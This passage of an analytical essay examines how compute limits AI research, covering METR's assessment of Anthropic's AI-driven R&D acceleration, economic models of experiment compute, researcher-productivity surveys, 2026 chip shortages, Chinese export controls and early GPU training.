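Epoch AI found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It started from reports of the company's computing bills and subtracted the estimated cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. Most of the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments, including rehearsals for the final runs. OpenAI rented nearly all its computers that year, so the bills cover almost all the computing it used.

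The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax have a firmer basis, because both companies had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year and MiniMax $141 million. Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs. About 40% of MiniMax's total came from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the other two companies.

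If most research compute goes to finding out what works, a company that can copy the leaders should need less research compute. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to learn from them. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because Z.ai is also behind the leaders but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from these three companies.

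OpenAI's spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI projected that the company would spend $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, up from $5 billion. If computing per dollar improved at its usual rate, the $9 billion would buy about two and a half times as much computing as the $5 billion did. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Those figures imply that a little over half of the 2025 budget went to research. If that share stayed the same, OpenAI would spend about $27 billion on research compute in 2026, but much of the new capacity may go to customers instead.

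A company that spends this much on trials clearly expects them to pay off. Its accounts do not show how much faster it would progress with twice as many, because a company can spend heavily on an input and already have about as much as it wants at the current price. Estimating that speedup requires studying the research itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had an unusual chance to study an AI company from the inside in 2026. Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff while the company prepared to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training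 compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could have mistaken the change for a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos model.

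The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the gap. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and all the benchmarks test tasks with clear answers. Overall, METR judges that progress on such tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

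METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hardware still contributed to progress, since if training compute grew as quickly as before, it added as much each year as before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. At this stage, the AI systems were mostly helping people and could not yet make very significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model.

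*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge the role of hardware. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

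I still give METR's judgement substantial weight, because its staff saw the hidden evidence and had the right to disclose when a finding depended on it. METR acknowledges two reasons for caution. It could lose future access by criticising the redactions, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

The cause of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The gain must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in compute or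 other inputs. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

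### How much of the gain came from experiment compute

METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle whether Anthropic also used much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did. If AI lets researchers come up with and code more ideas, each extra chip for testing those ideas becomes more valuable, so the company should buy more chips or move some from other work.

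Tadepalli works this out with Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. With compute unchanged, software progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But the laboratory now gets more out of each chip, and if the price per chip stays the same however many it uses, its best choice is to double its experiment compute too. That adds a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, and the two factors multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the speedup comes directly from AI and 45% from the extra compute. If AI and the extra compute together explain the 80% that METR attributes to AI, then AI directly accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration, the extra compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

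Some of METR's interviews support the idea. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Trying ten ideas instead of one takes more compute, unless each trial becomes much smaller. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a language model's summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats several of the interview quotations.

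The main weakness is that Tadepalli has no figure for Anthropic's experiment compute, and works out what a sensible company would have done. The answer depends heavily on what extra compute costs. Anthropic has to buy it in a tight market or take it from customers and training runs, so each further chip probably costs more than the last. A company should add compute until the benefit of one more chip equals its cost. If the value of research is proportional to its pace, and the cost of an extra chip rises by a factor m each time the company doubles its compute, a K-fold gain in labour should lead it to increase experiment compute by

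K^(0.55 / (0.55 + log₂ m)).

When m = 1, this gives Tadepalli's result, in which compute grows as much as labour. The table shows how the credit changes with other costs and with two other pairs of exponents from the economic models. In every row, the remaining 20% of the acceleration has other causes.

| Cost of an extra chip | Labour exponent | Share due to AI | Share due to extra experiment compute |
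|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.55 | 44% | 36% |
| Rises 15% with each doubling | 0.55 | 50% | 30% |
| Rises 50% with each doubling | 0.55 | 57% | 23% |
| Rises 2.5-fold with each doubling | 0.55 | 64% | 16% |
| Constant | 0.8 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 64% | 16% |
| Constant | 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 26% | 54% |

Tadepalli's main claim, that AI's share is below half, therefore fails with Greenblatt's exponents if the cost of an extra chip rises by more than about 15% with each doubling. That is a very small increase for a company as short of capacity as Anthropic, which rents some of its computers from SpaceX, a competitor. The broader claim that experiment compute contributed something is more robust. Barlark reports Tadepalli's reply that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling before AI's share of the joint gain reached 80%. If labour and compute are complements,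 AI's share would be below 75% even with a fourfold rise.

A company might also be slow to reallocate its chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve credit for 80% of the joint gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli considers this very unlikely because leading laboratories constantly think about how to divide their compute. That seems right, though a laboratory can review its plans every month and still wait a year for new chips.

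Part of the disagreement is about what "due to" means. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic adds compute because AI has made it worth adding. Without AI, the company would have gained neither the extra productivity nor the extra chips, so in one sense AI caused the whole 80%. But if the company had been unable to get more chips, it would have lost the part that Tadepalli assigns to compute. This second way of counting is more useful for judging what better hardware would do. It suggests that perhaps a sixth to a third of Anthropic's gain in speed depended on having chips for additional experiments, if the company did increase its experiment compute faster than before. Anthropic and METR may know whether it did, but nobody has published the figure.

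### How much faster the researchers are

The growth rate of training compute also affects how much AI must have helped the staff. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tried to calculate this from the public numbers. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose training compute used to provide a third of the growth in effective compute and software two-thirds. For that growth to double, software's contribution has to rise from two-thirds to five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5-fold. If each used to provide half, software's contribution has to rise threefold.

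Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so making software progress two to three times faster, a range that allows for some uncertainty about the speedup, requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. The easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra thinks AI may now need to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep up the new pace. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's own staff have informally reported.

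This agreement depends on the calculation's assumption that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If Anthropic instead increased compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, researchers would need to be only three times as productive for a threefold speedup in software, before accounting for the remaining problems being harder. The public evidence doesn't show whether the staff are exaggerating, compute and other obstacles are cancelling out much of their extra productivity, or Tadepalli is wrong about the added compute.

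It is also unclear what a person means by "twelve times". Redwood Research discusses the same problem with Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. One possible meaning is that AI is as useful to the company as having technical employees who, without AI, could do all their work four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Most survey respondents are probably thinking of something narrower, such as how quickly they finish a piece of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An AI system could greatly speed up engineering while barely speeding up research.

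METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings in a survey published in May, which asked people about both the speed of their work and its value to themselves, their team or their managers. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value. A July note by METR (2026) concludes that if Anthropic's researchers wrote eight times as much code, this would imply somewhat more than a twofold gain in the value of their work, partly because people may write code that contributes little to research, for example for enjoyment. The note's guess is that research as a whole would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent for labour gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

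Company surveys have more basic problems too. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in a risk report in February, and criticised its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even well-designed surveys can mislead, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging such effects.

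METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by randomly assigning participants to use either the older model Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. It was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure. The eight hours count only the time when a person was actively working, not time spent waiting for the computer. A similar experiment could directly measure how much hardware holds participants back by randomly giving some of them more GPUs.

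### Surveys of the wider field

The best-known survey about compute in AI research is now mostly of historical interest. In June and July 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies how they used compute and whether they had enough. *The Main Resource is the Human* reported the results in 2023. CSET has published the questionnaire and the code that selected the participants in *Compute Survey 2022*, but not the individual answers.

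CSET asked respondents which of five factors had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years: data, compute, algorithms, the number of researchers, or support for AI projects. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 59% chose compute. When CSET asked about the next ten years, only 40% did, and more people chose algorithms. CSET warned that self-interest might have influenced this answer, since researchers who design algorithms have a reason to believe algorithms will matter more.

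*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the survey, reports that over 500 participants were more concerned about limits on talent and data than about access to compute. Academics and people in industry mostly gave similar answers. CSET concluded that talent was probably a greater constraint than compute for most AI researchers. Yet when it asked participants why they had revised their projects, over three-quarters mentioned difficulty getting enough compute.

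These answers can all be true. A few large projects may use most of the compute and produce most of the progress, so a field can owe most of its progress to compute even while the typical researcher needs more colleagues. A researcher can also shrink a project to fit the available GPUs and then find that the smaller project needs another programmer more than another GPU.

AI Impacts asked more directly about the effect of hardware in its surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, it told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if hardware had become only five times cheaper, about half the fall on a logarithmic scale. It asked similar questions about halving research effort, funding, training data and progress in algorithms. The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, covered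 the same five inputs, although each person answered only some of the questions. On average, respondents thought the smaller fall in hardware prices would have reduced AI progress more than halving research effort would have.

Unlike the statistical studies, these answers can include how cheap computing helped people look for better algorithms. But nobody can check guesses about a hypothetical decade, and two respondents may have imagined quite different versions of it. The question is also about the price of hardware, so the answers provide little evidence about serial speed. By 2023 the respondents had seen ChatGPT, but not AI agents that run experiments or companies with annual computing budgets of $50 billion.

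Academics and staff at leading AI companies have good reasons to answer questions about compute differently. University researchers usually choose projects that their machines can handle, so they may not notice the ones they have ruled out. If some of the best methods help only in large models, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, a small laboratory may never see their benefits. Small laboratories also compete for students and staff with companies that pay far more. Leading companies have more good programmers, and their researchers have to test ideas at a scale where one trial can use thousands of chips.

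The CSET survey found few differences between universities and industry, probably because most people in industry did not work on the largest models either. Its lead author, Micah Musser, argued that policy should serve the whole field and "not just a few important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice for helping the average researcher in 2023, but it is a poor guide to what limits AI progress in 2026, now that language models of that kind account for much of the field's progress and spending.

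Researchers' answers may depend as much on when they were asked as on who employed them. In 2022, a researcher had to write and debug code before using any compute to test an idea, so skilled people were scarce almost everywhere. By late 2026, an AI agent could do much of that work in minutes, and the same researcher could have several experiments ready before the first one finished.

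## Shortages of chips and what they did to research

In 2026, the leading AI companies could not get as much compute as they wanted, and Chinese laboratories had much less. These shortages are the closest thing to an experiment on how hardware affects AI research, because some laboratories lost access to chips for reasons unrelated to their own work. The shortages delayed models, took computing time away from some teams, and pushed Chinese developers towards designs that need less computation. Their effect on the overall pace of research is much harder to estimate, because laboratories with few chips also differ from the others in money, staff and access to other companies' models.

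### Demand for tokens and the capacity to serve it

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the newest chips could produce and how many tokens people may want. By the end of 2025, buyers had 3.4 million GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that every user got at least 35 tokens a second.

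For each rack of 72 GPUs, Epoch AI calculated the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data. It took the longer of the two, because a rack can use spare arithmetic capacity to process new prompts while generating answers. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a GB200 rack could in theory generate more than 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then fitted its formula to 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. The fit implied that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, which cut the estimate to 400,000.

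Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI supposed that all the software engineers who used AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used it as heavily as Meta's staff do or as some Apple engineers' budgets allow. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second in total. The number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year, which gives the times in the table.

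| Length of prompt | Capacity | Time until the low demand estimate exceeds it | Time until the high estimate exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens/s | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens/s | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens/s | 10 months | Already exceeded |

Coding agents typically send prompts of about 25,000 tokens, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand, so the last two rows matter more for AI research than the first.

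The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the chips that provide the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, but it doesn't subtract the chips busy with training and experiments. The tenfold growth in tokens combines those from large and small models, and models keep getting more efficient, so a given task needs less computing. Epoch AI thinks the chips could have served all the tokens the world was using in early 2026, as long as prompts were not very long. The likely shortage is therefore in capacity for long agent sessions with large models, and ordinary chatbot users can switch to smaller models.

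### Competition for chips in 2026

Companies were already rationing compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's subscribers used up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week reached four million. Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that in June Google limited Meta's use of Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to save tokens.

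The shortage affected researchers too. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) in *The Wall Street Journal*. At OpenAI he works on methods for building models, according to *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026).

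Shazeer left after the cut, but not necessarily because of it. Even a researcher whom Google valued so highly could not get all the compute he wanted. But the other project got the chips, so Google's research as a whole may not have slowed. Measuring the shortage's effect on research would require knowing what Shazeer's team would have found with those chips and how much less the other project would have achieved without them.

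Google also protects research at the expense of customers. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the most advanced work at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets computing capacity first, even when this limits cloud sales (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue had just grown 82% in a year, so giving up sales was expensive. Customers can therefore face a much worse shortage than a company's own researchers do.

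### Unused chips during a shortage

Some chips sit idle even when laboratories are short of them. San Francisco Compute, a company that rents out computing power from other firms' data centres, sends its technology chief around the world to look for capacity in unlikely places, including remote rural America, according to Clark and colleagues. A laboratory that needs 20,000 closely connected GPUs cannot instead use a few hundred in each of a hundred buildings. A firm may also have rented chips for a project that is running late, and be unable or unwilling to sublet them in the meantime. Even a fully booked chip may run at only a fraction of its full arithmetic speed.

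Leading laboratories also control less of the world's supply than their spending suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes other large uses, including recommendation systems, biology, robotics and image generation. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's total has grown somewhat more slowly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A laboratory can grow faster than the total for a while by outbidding other users, which relieves its own shortage but makes theirs worse.

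According to an index linked from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), renting NVIDIA's B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. New American rules had just restricted Chinese customers' access to data centres elsewhere in Asia, and those data centres were looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. The fall suggests that some capacity was briefly without a buyer, but one month of falling prices is weak evidence that the shortage is ending.

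Investors' doubts about future profits can prolong a chip shortage, and they are weak evidence about whether researchers have enough chips now. An investor who thinks that a data centre may lose money in 2030 won't build it, even if customers would use all its capacity today. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI pointed out that investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief in 2024 when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Epoch AI expected investors to fund growth in steps of about tenfold and to wait for profits after each one.

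### Chinese laboratories under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the largest Chinese data centres are much less powerful than the largest American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. They estimated each building's power capacity from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100s by late November, or 18 times as much as Huawei's.

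These figures compare peak speeds, which favours Huawei. Its 910C chip has roughly a third of the peak speed of NVIDIA's B300, but Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a B300 does eight to ten times as much useful work as a 910C in training. The 14-fold gap between the two sites is therefore probably more like 35- to 40-fold for training. Cunningham estimates that the B300's advantage is only three- to fivefold when running finished models, where memory matters more. Export controls should therefore slow the main training run more than reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text.

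Huawei cannot easily make up for slower chips by making more of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as NVIDIA. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand already exceeded supply. Fast memory chips are a particular bottleneck. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease by 2028, but by then it expects NVIDIA to get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times.

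However, comparisons of factories and data centres understate the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, which also rent NVIDIA chips abroad. According to an estimate in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), these rentals provided the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, and could provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

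An American rule that took effect on 19 November could stop much of this. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone who supplies American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the data centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s could complete an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP in about an hour. They would take two and a half years to complete the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Cunningham estimates at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A laboratory limited to that many chips could still test many ideas in small models, but it could not find out which ones work in a large model.

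### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called computing resources the biggest AI gap between China and the United States, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The remark comes from a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, and Fortune (2026) noted in July that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Liang was raising money at the time, so he may have had a reason to emphasise a problem that money could partly solve. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had already reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that developers prefer Western chips when they can get them because Chinese software for AI chips is unstable and poorly documented.

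People at two other Chinese companies expect delays from the new rule. Z.ai originally planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and later hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but losing foreign chips could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. The Business Times attributed both forecasts to anonymous sources, who may have wanted to show that the rule was harmful.

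Moonshot's forecast could help test the economic models of research. If the pace of research is proportional to compute^0.45, as Greenblatt assumes, Moonshot would have to lose nearly 80% of its compute for its pace to halve. The loss would have to be 64% with an exponent of 0.67, and 97% with an exponent of 0.2. Nobody has published how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad, and even that figure would allow only a rough test, because the interval between models also includes the time to train them.

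### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek became known for methods that save computing. It trains models with 8-bit numbers, and it developed multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each conversation's key-value cache. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method, and Epoch AI calculates that this requires three to four times as much arithmetic in the attention step when the model generates text. In return, the chip reads far less data from memory.

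The chip shortage probably encouraged this work, but no one can observe what DeepSeek would have done with plenty of chips. American companies also have good reasons to save compute, and many use mixture-of-experts models and low-precision numbers. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, companies with far more chips can use them too. These methods let Chinese laboratories build models they would otherwise lack the compute to build, but they do little to close the gap in effective compute.

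Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so Cunningham estimates that training took 10²⁵ FLOP and about 33 days. The main obstacle was the chips' small memories. Meituan's engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways and grouped the machines so that those exchanging the most data had the fastest links, which raised throughput by about 30%. In outside tests, LongCat performed at the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

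For Kimi K3, a more demanding example, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips would take about 49 days to do the main training run, with a range of 33 to 146 days, while the same number of NVIDIA's chips could do it in five. The final run may take a fifth or less of a project's total compute, with much of the rest going to experiments. If it takes a fifth, and the ratio of speeds is the same for all the work, the whole project would take about eight months on the Huawei chips and less than one month on the NVIDIA chips. Most of the delay would then come from the experiments rather than the final run, where an extra six weeks might be tolerable.

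### Why the lag is hard to interpret

In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese models as catching up with American ones. Four months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Either way, the lag seems short for companies with so few chips, and some people conclude that chips matter less than the United States thinks.

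That conclusion doesn't follow, because a very large compute gap would produce a lag of only about nine months if everyone's software improves quickly. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has software as good as the leaders' but a twenty-fifth of their training compute. If the leaders' effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as Epoch AI's best guesses imply, the Chinese laboratory is ten months behind. If software improves only twofold a year, the lag is 17 months. The real gap in training compute may be much smaller than 25-fold because of rented chips, in which case some of the lag must come from worse software.

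Access to American technology further complicates the comparison. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a part built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, including through smuggled chips, researchers returning from American companies, and distillation from American models' answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output.

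Distillation saves a laboratory some compute because, by training on the answers of another company's model, it can skip many of the trials that company ran to produce them. American companies have become better at preventing this, and one person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that these safeguards had already helped delay GLM-5.5. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The loss of distillation and the loss of foreign chips came within months of each other, so we can't tell from the delays in late 2026 how much each one matters.

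Chinese start-ups also have less money than OpenAI. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first funding round and Moonshot $3.5 billion in its latest, while OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone. Even without export controls, the start-ups would have had much less compute. A better test would be to compare a few Chinese laboratories before and after the new rule, using records of their compute, staff and use of distillation. If the rule holds, someone with access to those records could do this by the end of 2027.

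### University researchers

University laboratories have been short of chips for much longer. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest AI computers have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A university group with eight H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do 10²¹ FLOP in less than four days. The same group would need about 240 years to complete Kimi K3's main training run.

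A research group with few chips can still contribute a great deal. Researchers at Stanford developed FlashAttention, for example, and small machines are enough to invent and test better kernels, optimisers and ways of selecting data. But the group cannot check whether its ideas work in the largest models, and it has to leave questions that arise only in those models to companies with more chips.

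Chips alone cannot explain the difference in output between universities and companies, since companies also have more money and engineers. A fairer comparison would be to give randomly chosen university groups a thousand times more compute for two years and see what they work on and find. Even then, a group of five students might not have the engineering skills to use the extra compute well.

### The time needed to add supply

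More money doesn't produce more compute immediately. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning to use, for different amounts of investment.

| What has to happen | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
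| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of computers would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. It expected growth to slow soon after 2025, so researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments than they otherwise could. That slowdown isn't visible yet, since OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026. Some builders have also been much faster than the table suggests. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

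China has abundant electricity but too few good chips. Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* that Horinger will reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. American companies can buy the best chips but have to find power for them. The largest data centres now need more than a gigawatt, and large American power plants have typically taken two to six years to build. Federal environmental reviews took another four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now. If a town or county bans new data centres, a company has to find another site with enough power and restart local approvals.

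Pichai says Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead. A company that decides in December 2026 that its researchers need another gigawatt of computing capacity will probably get it in late 2028 or 2029. Until then, it can run more experiments only by using its existing chips more efficiently, reassigning chips that serve customers, or outbidding other buyers for capacity.

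## Tests of differently built chips

A laboratory that cannot get enough of the usual chips could try a different kind. Around 2010, researchers moved neural networks from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs), which cut some training times from weeks to about a day. Several newer designs now compete with GPUs. Some generate text for a single user several times faster than GPUs do, with models in practical use. Others calculate with electric currents or light, and have so far run mostly small models.

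### Graphics chips and neural networks

Slow training kept neural networks small in the 2000s. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng listed four recent networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken weeks on an ordinary processor. Splitting the work among many processors was difficult because each update to the parameters depends on the previous one.

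An NVIDIA GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores, trained single layers 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core processor running well-optimised code, with the largest gains on the largest layers. The card could train a layer with 45 million parameters on a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor needed more than a day. Training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day. AI chips have improved by 36% a year at constant precision, and at that rate gains of 12 to 72 times would take 8 to 14 years.

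Only programs that suited the card achieved these gains. When Raina and his co-authors used it to multiply two tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the job took 20 milliseconds, of which 0.5% was spent on arithmetic and the rest on copying numbers to and from the card. They therefore kept all the parameters in the card's own memory and sent training examples over in large batches. A network built from many small tables still ran only about ten times faster. For another learning method, sparse coding, they had to invent a new parallel algorithm, which ran 5 to 15 times faster than earlier ones.

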